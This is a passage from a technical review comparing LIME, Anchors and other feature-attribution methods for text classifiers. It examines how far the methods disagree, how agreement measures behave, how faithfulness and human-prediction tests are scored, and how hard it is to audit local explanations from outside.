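Two lists of 20 tokens with a similarity of 0.27 share eight or nine tokens. That is low for explanations of the same decision, but well above chance. Two random lists of 20 from an abstract with 200 distinct tokens would share only two on average, for a similarity of about 0.05.

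The average agreement between LIME and Anchors was almost the same, 0.25, on the three fake-news headlines for which the BERT-based detector had an anchor. But those headlines have only eight to ten words, and choosing the same numbers of words at random would have given an average of about 0.29. So only the medical figure is evidence of some agreement.

The medical agreement figures come from only five of the 5,000 abstracts the model classified, one per category. The researchers chose abstracts that the model classified correctly and that contained unambiguous medical terms. They conclude that agreement between methods rises with the model's performance. The table roughly shows that pattern, but with one abstract per category, the differences could be due to either the category or the particular abstract. For Anchors, agreement may even fall as performance improves, since confident predictions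 tend to have many equally valid anchors.

They also conclude that methods of the same family agree most, because LIME and SHAP average 0.31 and the two gradient methods average 0.30. But Input × Gradient and occlusion, which belong to different families, average 0.29, and in three of the five abstracts the two methods that agreed most came from different families. LIME and Anchors both perturb the text, but these results make that a weak reason to expect them to agree.

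Part of the mismatch may be noise. The researchers gave LIME 1,000 perturbations per abstract and describe this as well above the default, but the LIME package's default is 5,000. They used a single seed, so they can't compare LIME's agreement with SHAP to its agreement with itself across seeds. Some of the lists must have had fewer than 20 distinct tokens, because two sets of 20 can't produce the lowest reported similarity, 0.036. Perhaps a repeated token took up several places on a list but counted only once.

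### Where the disagreement problem came from

In 2019, two researchers argued that attention shares don't explain a model's decisions, partly because those shares correlate poorly with other explanations. Others then began to use such correlations to judge the quality of explanations. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues asked whether the established methods even agreed with each other.

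The researchers tested DistilBERT and a bidirectional LSTM on five datasets: two of film reviews (IMDB and SST-2), two for judging whether one sentence implies another (SNLI and MNLI), and one for judging whether two Quora questions are duplicates. They trained three copies of each model and explained 500 texts from each dataset using attention, LIME and four gradient-based methods, but not Anchors. Of the gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients on the way from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values on those two inputs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on these two methods to approximate Shapley values.

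Their measure was Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings of all $n$ tokens in a text:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of token pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number that appear in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings have an average τ of 0.

Excluding attention and pairs of methods that are related by design, the average τ was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On DistilBERT, two methods therefore ordered about 55% of token pairs the same way on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

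| Dataset | LIME and Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Same pair, DistilBERT | Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, LSTM | Same pair, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| MNLI | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SNLI | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their rankings on DistilBERT are almost unrelated. Methods with a shared origin therefore don't necessarily give similar explanations, and this also applies to LIME and Anchors, both developed by Ribeiro and colleagues.

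Sampling noise can't explain all of this disagreement. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't use random samples, yet their τ on DistilBERT was only 0.05 to 0.22, compared with 0.25 to 0.87 on the LSTM. Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) offer a partial reason in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They point out that the two methods give nearly the same scores on some simple networks, but that the proof of this excludes networks with skip connections, which carry numbers past a layer unchanged. Transformers have skip connections throughout. LSTMs don't meet all of the proof's conditions either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

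Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between explanation methods does not measure their quality. Several rankings of a text's words may be equally faithful, so disagreement does not mean that at most one of their methods is close to the right explanation of DistilBERT. This conclusion also counts against treating a word as more reliable because LIME and Anchors both highlight it, as Szczepański and colleagues did with "Turkey".

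Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeat the argument with the same correlations, so the later paper isn't independent confirmation. In 2021 they recommended diagnostic tests of each method, and in 2022 they suggested that people also check whether explanations fit human intuition, alongside such tests. The earlier advice is better, because an explanation that fits intuition is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) similarly reports weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and a measure derived from Shapley values, though only on selected sentences.

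Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. They also compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. They list Anchors as a related method but didn't test it. Their text classifier was an LSTM that sorted news into topics, so the text results don't directly carry over to transformers.

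In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The peer-reviewed version (Krishna et al., 2024) keeps the main finding that methods often disagree and that people choose between them using improvised rules.

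One proposed remedy, from *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the classifier in a way that lets developers control how much its explanations disagree. This may make a new classifier easier to work with, but it doesn't help explain one already in use, and explanations that agree because of this training aren't necessarily more accurate.

### What each measure counts as agreement

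The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had several kinds of disagreement in mind. Of the 25, 21 mentioned different top words or features, 19 mentioned opposite signs and 18 mentioned a different order. Almost all of them (24) thought that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable in size. Krishna and colleagues turned these views into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common.
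- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation compares the order of a chosen set of features, using Spearman's coefficient, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's τ.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in that set that both explanations put in the same order.

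For two lists of equal length, feature agreement ($F$) and Jaccard similarity ($J$) are related by $J=F/(2-F)$, so lists that share half their words have an $F$ of 0.5 and a $J$ of 0.33.

In an invented example, two methods explain why a classifier labelled "A dull plot but truly lovely music" as positive.

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| lovely | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| dull | −0.30 | −0.25 |
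| truly | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| music | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| plot | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| but | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| a | +0.01 | +0.05 |

Most people would say that these explanations agree. Both put "lovely" first and "dull" second, with the same signs, so all four top-$k$ measures are 1 for the top two words. But the other five words are in reverse order, so only 11 of the 21 pairs match when ranked by size, and τ is just 0.05. The differences that lower τ are about 0.01 and could easily be sampling noise.

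If Method B instead gave every word Method A's score with the opposite sign, τ would be 1 with words ranked by the absolute value of their scores, but sign agreement would be 0. "Lovely" would then count as evidence for the positive label in one explanation and against it in the other.

Neely and colleagues found a real case like the one in the table. In a sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ was 0.01. Their average τ of 0.11 for DistilBERT may therefore largely reflect disagreement about the order of words that hardly matter, and it doesn't mean that the methods picked unrelated top words.

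Rank agreement can mislead too, because it can be low even when two methods pick the same words. On the news texts, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. But two lists of the same 11 words in random order would match in one position on average, a score of 1/11, or 0.09. On the same texts, LIME's rank correlation with other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6.

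Agreement also depends on how many top words are compared. *PLEX* (2025) introduces an explanation method for classifiers built on large language models and compares it with LIME on an emotion-detection task. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time. Their overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily as more words were included. The paper interprets the rise as a growing consensus on the broader set of important words.

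The invented example shows why that doesn't follow. Its feature agreement for lists of one to seven words is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.50, 0.60, 0.83 and 1. It dips and recovers as in PLEX, although the two methods disagree completely about the order of the lower five words. Feature agreement always reaches 1 when the lists include every word, because both lists then contain the same words.

An anchor doesn't fit these measures well because its words are unranked and it gives no scores to the words outside it. Suppose the anchor for the music review is "lovely". Ranking "lovely" above the six other words orders only six of the 21 pairs and leaves the rest tied. Even though "lovely" is also LIME's top word, τ can't exceed 6/21, or about 0.29, unless the formula adjusts for ties.

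An anchor supports the label as a whole, so we also can't assume that each of its words has a positive effect. In the anchor "not" and "bad", for example, "bad" can lower the probability of a positive label whenever "not" is missing. The least flawed comparison is therefore still the overlap between the anchor's words and the same number of top-ranked words from the other method.

### When a disagreement is informative

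Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements reveal little about the model, because the methods calculate different quantities. Their survey covers methods that divide a prediction among the features. Using such a method requires choosing what it means for a feature to be absent (the "value function"), what to compare the input with (the "baseline"), and which altered inputs to try. Gradient methods may also require choosing a path from the baseline to the input. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

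They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and use the same units, such as words or tokens.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ once these points match.

Several of the comparisons above would fail the first step. In the medical study, for example, occlusion explains a probability, while Input × Gradient explains a raw score. Krishna and colleagues' results on images fit the argument better. LIME and KernelSHAP used the same image regions as features and had a feature agreement of 0.95. But an image may have only a few regions, which makes high overlap easier to reach.

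The principle is too strict if taken literally. Sarpong and Commey describe each method as a point in a space of choices, and say that methods disagree because they occupy different points. Two methods that made all the same choices would then be the same method, so any disagreement between them would be a calculation error and would reveal nothing about the model. It is more useful to adopt a weaker principle, that a disagreement can be informative if the researcher knows which choice caused it. For instance, if a word's LIME weight changes sign when a mask token replaces the deleted word, the change shows how the classifier reacts to a gap.

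### The four steps applied to LIME and Anchors

With their default settings, LIME and Anchors fail the first two steps, and the third needs extra runs.

| What has to match | LIME | Anchors (Alibi) | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | probability | label | let LIME explain the label, coded as 1 or 0 |
| Units | distinct words | every occurrence of a word, plus punctuation | split the text the same way and treat occurrences separately |
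| Absent word | deleted | replaced with "UNK" | use the mask token in both |
| Altered texts | any number of words removed, with more weight on copies close to the original | a coin flip for each word, all copies weighted equally | use coin flips and equal weights in both |
| Approximation error | sampling noise | sampling noise and a greedy search | use more perturbations and a wider beam, or run every version of a short text |

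Making LIME explain the predicted label, as Anchors does, can hide a word's effect on the probability. If a prediction is so confident that no perturbation changes its label, this version of LIME gives every word a weight of 0. Ordinary LIME might still show that "lovely" raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99. Researchers who use the matched version for a fair comparison should therefore keep the ordinary weights too.

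The options described earlier can give LIME and Anchors the same units and the same replacement for absent words, so both would compare the text with a fixed blank. Giving them the same altered texts is harder, because it means changing how LIME draws its perturbations.

For the third step, a researcher could rerun LIME with ten times as many perturbations and see which top words change. Anchors needs a wider beam as well as more perturbations. If several anchors are equally good, the researcher should compare LIME with all of them.

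For the classifier "(not and bad) or good", the earlier simplified comparison used the same output and perturbations for both methods and had no sampling error. LIME still gave weight to all three words, while the anchor was "good" alone. Under the fourth step, this counts as a substantive disagreement.

LIME and Anchors disagree because LIME estimates each word's average effect on the prediction, while Anchors looks for a set of words sufficient to produce it. No setting can remove this difference. Sarpong and Commey's protocol doesn't cover it because they designed the protocol for methods that score every feature, and they treat Anchors as a borderline case.

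## Which method describes the model better or helps people predict it?

In direct comparisons, LIME scores higher on some tests and Anchors on others, mostly depending on whether the test rewards a list of influential words or a reliable rule. These comparisons all date from before 2025, and the main ones used older kinds of classifier, so they are only historical background for transformers.

### What each test rewards

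| Test | What researchers measure | Which method it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Local fit | How closely the surrogate matches the classifier on perturbations | each method, by its own measure |
| Removal | How far the output changes without the highlighted words | LIME |
| Keeping only | Whether the label survives when only the highlighted words remain | Anchors, up to a point |
| Human-marked words | Overlap with the words people chose as reasons | neither (plausibility only) |
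| Prediction by people | How well people guess the classifier's output | Anchors, if people may skip cases |

LIME and Anchors can't be ranked by local fit because they measure it differently. LIME's $R^2$ measures how well its linear model fits the classifier's probabilities across all perturbations, while an anchor's precision is the share of perturbations containing the anchor that keep the original label. The way anchors are constructed only ensures high precision, although Ribeiro and colleagues call them faithful by construction. If no perturbation changes the label, every possible rule has a precision of 1.

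Tests that delete the highlighted words favor LIME, because a LIME weight estimates the effect of removing a word. An anchor doesn't estimate that effect, so the label can stay the same after a correct anchor is deleted, as it did with the classifier "(not and bad) or good". Deleting the three words that LIME highlights in that example makes the label negative, but LIME highlights more words than the anchor contains. LIME's top word is also the anchor, so deleting only that word would leave the label unchanged. A fair test therefore has to delete the same number of words for both methods.

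A valid anchor can fail a test that keeps only the highlighted words, even though that test seems suited to Anchors, because Anchors measures sufficiency with about half the other words still in place. The invented classifier that requires six of ten positive words has a valid anchor with only five of them, since nearly every perturbation also keeps at least one of the other five. If only the anchor's words remain, the review is one positive word short and becomes negative. Deleting the anchor's words instead also leaves five positive words, so the label changes again and the anchor passes the removal test.

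Both tests also give a transformer unnatural text, so some of the change in output may be a reaction to the damage.

### Weights and rules on film reviews

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues concluded in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (2024) that explanations made of word scores have higher fidelity than those made of rules. Their fidelity figures include neither LIME nor Anchors, so they don't show whether LIME, which scores words, has higher fidelity than Anchors, which gives rules.

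They explained a linear support vector classifier, which adds up a score for each word. It was trained on IMDB reviews and was 86% accurate. They measured fidelity as the share of reviews on which a surrogate gave the same label as the classifier, but could do this only for surrogates of the whole model. Logistic regression matched the classifier on at least 99% of reviews, a decision tree on 76% to 88%, and a shorter set of rules on 55% to 63%. Logistic regression also adds up word scores, so it can copy a linear classifier almost perfectly. The order might have been reversed for a classifier built from if-then rules.

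For LIME, they removed sets of words $S$ from a review $x$ and computed a correlation:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}w_i,\ f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

The first quantity is the sum of the removed words' LIME weights, and the second is the actual drop in the output. Anchors gives no weights, so its rules were scored by how often they were correct. The averages come from 50 reviews, with classifiers that used between 10 and 10,000 of the most common words.

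| Words the classifier could use | LIME: correlation | Anchors: share correct | Anchors: coverage | Anchors: words per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.02 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.40 |

LIME's 0.92 is a correlation and Anchors' 0.65 is a share of correct cases, so the two figures don't show that LIME is better. The correlation does show that LIME's weights predict the effect of removing words from a linear model. With ten words, it falls to about zero, probably because few reviews contain more than a couple of them.

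For Anchors, the figure of 0.65 matters more than the comparison. Cesarini and colleagues define it as a share of all reviews, but the rules apply to only 7% of reviews, so that can't be right. It is probably the share of reviews containing a rule's words that get the rule's label. If so, rules that should hold in about 95% of perturbations of one review held in only about 65% of the other reviews they applied to. Guessing would be right about half the time. Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors so that readers could apply them to new texts, but rules made of one or two words from a film review don't seem to carry over well.

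Both methods also got a perfect score for returning the same explanation after a change of seed. This is hard to believe, because Lopardo and Garreau got different anchors from repeated runs even for very simple classifiers. Perhaps the new seed never affected the sampling.

### Matching the words that people mark

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) scored both methods against the words that human annotators considered essential to the correct label. The classifier, an LSTM with attention, was about 81% accurate at deciding whether a premise implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. In one pair, the premise is "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis is "The kids are frowning".

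The researchers ran each method twice per pair, altering one sentence at a time. They combined $P$, the share of a method's words that people had marked, and $R$, the share of people's words that the method found, into a single score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The last row below follows from the marked share of each sentence and shows what highlighting every word would score.

| | Premise: $P$ | $R$ | $F_1$ | Hypothesis: $P$ | $R$ | $F_1$ |
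|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 61% | 48% | 54% | 57% | 67% | 62% |
| Anchors | 42% | 20% | 27% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Every word | 19% | 100% | 31% | 35% | 100% | 52% |

The methods score similarly on the hypothesis, and neither does much better than highlighting everything. On the premise, LIME scores twice as high as Anchors, which does worse than highlighting everything because it finds only a fifth of the marked words. Anchors was faster, taking 10 seconds per pair while LIME took 64.

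The low premise score may reflect the classifier more than Anchors. When Anchors alters the premise, it leaves the hypothesis intact, so if the hypothesis alone almost settles the label, a sufficient rule needs few or no words from the premise. Thorne and colleagues do report that the premise anchors were closer than LIME's words to what the model attended to. If a model mostly ignores the premise, an explanation of it should agree poorly with people on the premise, since people read both sentences. Nobody tested whether this classifier ignores the premise, but because it might, the table can't be used to rank the methods by faithfulness.

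The evidence on transformers is newer but covers LIME and not Anchors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared six explanation methods on five models, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. Three machine-learning experts annotated the important words in 100 film reviews and 100 tweets. On the reviews, LIME's agreement with the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for BERT-base and 0.97 for DeBERTa-xlarge, while SHAP never exceeded 0.66. But on the tweets, LIME scored 0.47 for BERT-base, below SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation.

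How agreement changes with model size depends partly on the explanation method. LIME's agreement was highest for the largest models, which might suggest that these models pick out words more as people do. But when layer-wise relevance propagation explained the same models, agreement on the reviews fell from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.20 for the largest.

Mersha and colleagues used three more measures: how much the scores change after small edits to the text, how different the explanations for two classes are, and whether two trained copies of a model that differ more in attention also differ more in their explanations. A display of the attention weights scored 0.9999 on the last measure, as expected, because that measure compares explanations with attention. On the reviews, the same display agreed least with people for the three largest models. None of the measures tests whether the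 prediction changes when the highlighted words are removed, or stays the same when only those words are kept. The study therefore shows that LIME's explanations of transformers look convincing to experts and are fairly stable, but not whether they are faithful to the model.

### Can people predict the model?

A person who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new text. Ribeiro and colleagues made this their standard in 2016 and split it into coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how often those predictions are right) and effort. In their 2018 paper, they call this precision "human precision" to distinguish it from an anchor's precision.

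In the 2018 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues report that people predicted a model's behavior on new cases with higher precision and much less effort when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or none. The part of the study closest to text classification used a system that answers questions about a picture, where an anchor consists of words from the question. They cut the system's possible answers from 1,000 to 5, which made prediction easier than it would be in practice. One example shows why anchors can help. For a photo of a dog, the anchor was the word "What", and the system answered "dog" even when asked what floor was in the picture.

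Human precision counts only the predictions people choose to make, so it favors a method that tells them when not to guess. Suppose an anchor applies to 100 of 1,000 new reviews. Someone who predicts only those and gets 95 right has a human precision of 95%. Someone else applies LIME's weights to all 1,000 reviews and gets 650 right, or 65%. If the person with the anchor also has to guess the other 900 and gets half of them right, their total is 545, or about 55%, which is lower than LIME's. Human precision is a reasonable measure when users can pass difficult cases to someone else, but overall accuracy is more useful when they need to understand how the model behaves on all inputs.

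In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME, Anchors and three methods of their own on text and tables. People tried to predict the model's output on new inputs and, in a separate test, on altered ones. Clear gains were rare. LIME helped on tables, and one of the researchers' own methods helped with altered inputs, but neither LIME nor Anchors clearly helped on text. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, which is a good reason to distrust studies that rely only on such ratings.

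*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reprints some of the accuracies from that study and compares them with those of a program trained to simulate the user.

| | People | Program, 16 training examples | Program, 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70.7% ± 6.9 | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Anchors | 75.8% ± 8.5 | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| LIME | 81.9% ± 8.8 | 94.2% | 100% |

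The human figures probably come from the tabular data, where LIME clearly helped. Their margins of error are wider than the six-point gap between LIME and Anchors, so they don't show which method is better. The program's results rank the two methods in the same order, but the program received the explanation of each case it had to predict. LIME's signed weights can reveal the label, so a perfect score may mean only that the program learned to add them up.

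Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), in *MaNtLE*, found the opposite order, again on tabular data. MaNtLE is a language model that looks at about ten of a classifier's decisions and writes a sentence describing the pattern. The researchers automatically applied each method's explanations to three datasets and four kinds of classifier, and counted how often the explanations gave the same label as the classifier. These figures are averages over the twelve combinations, using MaNtLE's best version.

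| | Cases used for the explanation | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 51% |
| Anchors | 65% | 60% |
| MaNtLE | 72% | 55% |

The paper highlights the left-hand column, where MaNtLE leads. Anchors does best on new cases, which are the better test of understanding. But no method could run the classifier more than 15 times, so LIME had one perturbation per case instead of its usual thousands. The table therefore shows that LIME fails with almost no data, but it is little evidence of how LIME performs in normal use.

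Menon and colleagues removed that limit in a study with 23 online workers, who predicted an income classifier's output before and after seeing explanations. With LIME, predictions improved in 15% of cases and got worse in 38%. With Anchors, they improved in 19% and got worse in 31%. Both methods made predictions worse more often than they improved them, while MaNtLE's sentences improved predictions in 46% of cases and made them worse in 19%. The difference between LIME and Anchors is small for so few participants, and a table with five features is much simpler than a paragraph of text.

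Cesarini and colleagues did use text, but their 42 participants judged whether a review was positive or negative instead of predicting the classifier's output. Participants sometimes saw an explanation as a hint, and the researchers timed their answers. Anchors cut response times the most, so the researchers call it the most useful. But an anchor of one or two words is also quicker to read than a list, and they don't report whether the answers were right. When 39 participants chose the explanation they trusted most, two chose LIME and one chose Anchors. The other 36 preferred explanations of the whole model, often because the words sounded as if they belonged in a film review. How plausible the words sound doesn't show which method describes the classifier better.

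### Can an outsider catch a false explanation?

The faithfulness tests above require running the classifier at will. A rejected job applicant can't do that, and the company controls both the classifier and the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked what an outside auditor could verify by collecting the decisions and explanations that many people received.

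Their auditor receives $n$ random inputs, each with the classifier's label and an explanation, and can't choose the inputs or run the classifier. An explanation is a region around the input and a simple model that should match the classifier there. For an anchor, the region is every input that satisfies the rule, and the simple model always gives the rule's label. An explanation's error is the share of real inputs in its region on which the simple model differs from the classifier. The auditor wants to know how many of the explanations have an error above some limit.

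The answer depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of real inputs that fall in the smallest region. For an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and constants $c$ and $c'$, the auditor can need more than

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c'\varepsilon}}$$

inputs. With fewer, every auditing procedure has some classifier and some set of explanations for which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Only inputs that land inside a region can test its explanation, and small regions catch few of them. Pooling thin evidence from many regions doesn't solve this. In the case that the proof constructs, a handful of inputs in a region reveals nothing about whether its explanation is true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe a procedure that works when the regions are large.

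Under the simplified bound described earlier, confirming that an anchor has a precision of 0.95 takes at least 45 matching texts, all with the rule's label.

| Share of real texts that contain the anchor | Texts needed for 45 matches |
|---|---|
| 12% | 375 |
| 7% | about 640 |
| 0.1% | 45,000 |
| one in a million | 45 million |

The coverage that Anchors software reports can make an anchor seem to apply more often than it does, because by default it comes from coin flips rather than real texts. The three-word anchor for the Turkey headline, "rehab", "Turkey" and "through", has a coin-flip coverage of 0.125, but hardly any other headline contains all three words, so an outsider could wait years for a second example. LIME is even harder to audit because its output doesn't specify which texts the explanation applies to, so the auditor would first have to decide which texts count as close to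 the original.

The theorem assumes a classifier with two labels and data in which, at any point, at least one feature varies continuously. Text doesn't meet the second assumption, because a word is either present or absent. The theorem also describes the worst case, so a particular classifier may be easier to audit. The counting in the table needs none of these assumptions, because when a rule applies to almost no real texts, there are almost none to check it against.

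Someone who can run the classifier can write and test as many texts containing the anchor as they like, so 45 runs may be enough no matter how rare the rule is. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg want third-party auditors to have more access than the public.

An explanation can pass an audit of its precision and still mislead. The 2018 paper includes an anchor with the words "male" and "black" for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. If another rule were just as precise without mentioning race, a company could show that rule instead, and it would also pass the audit.
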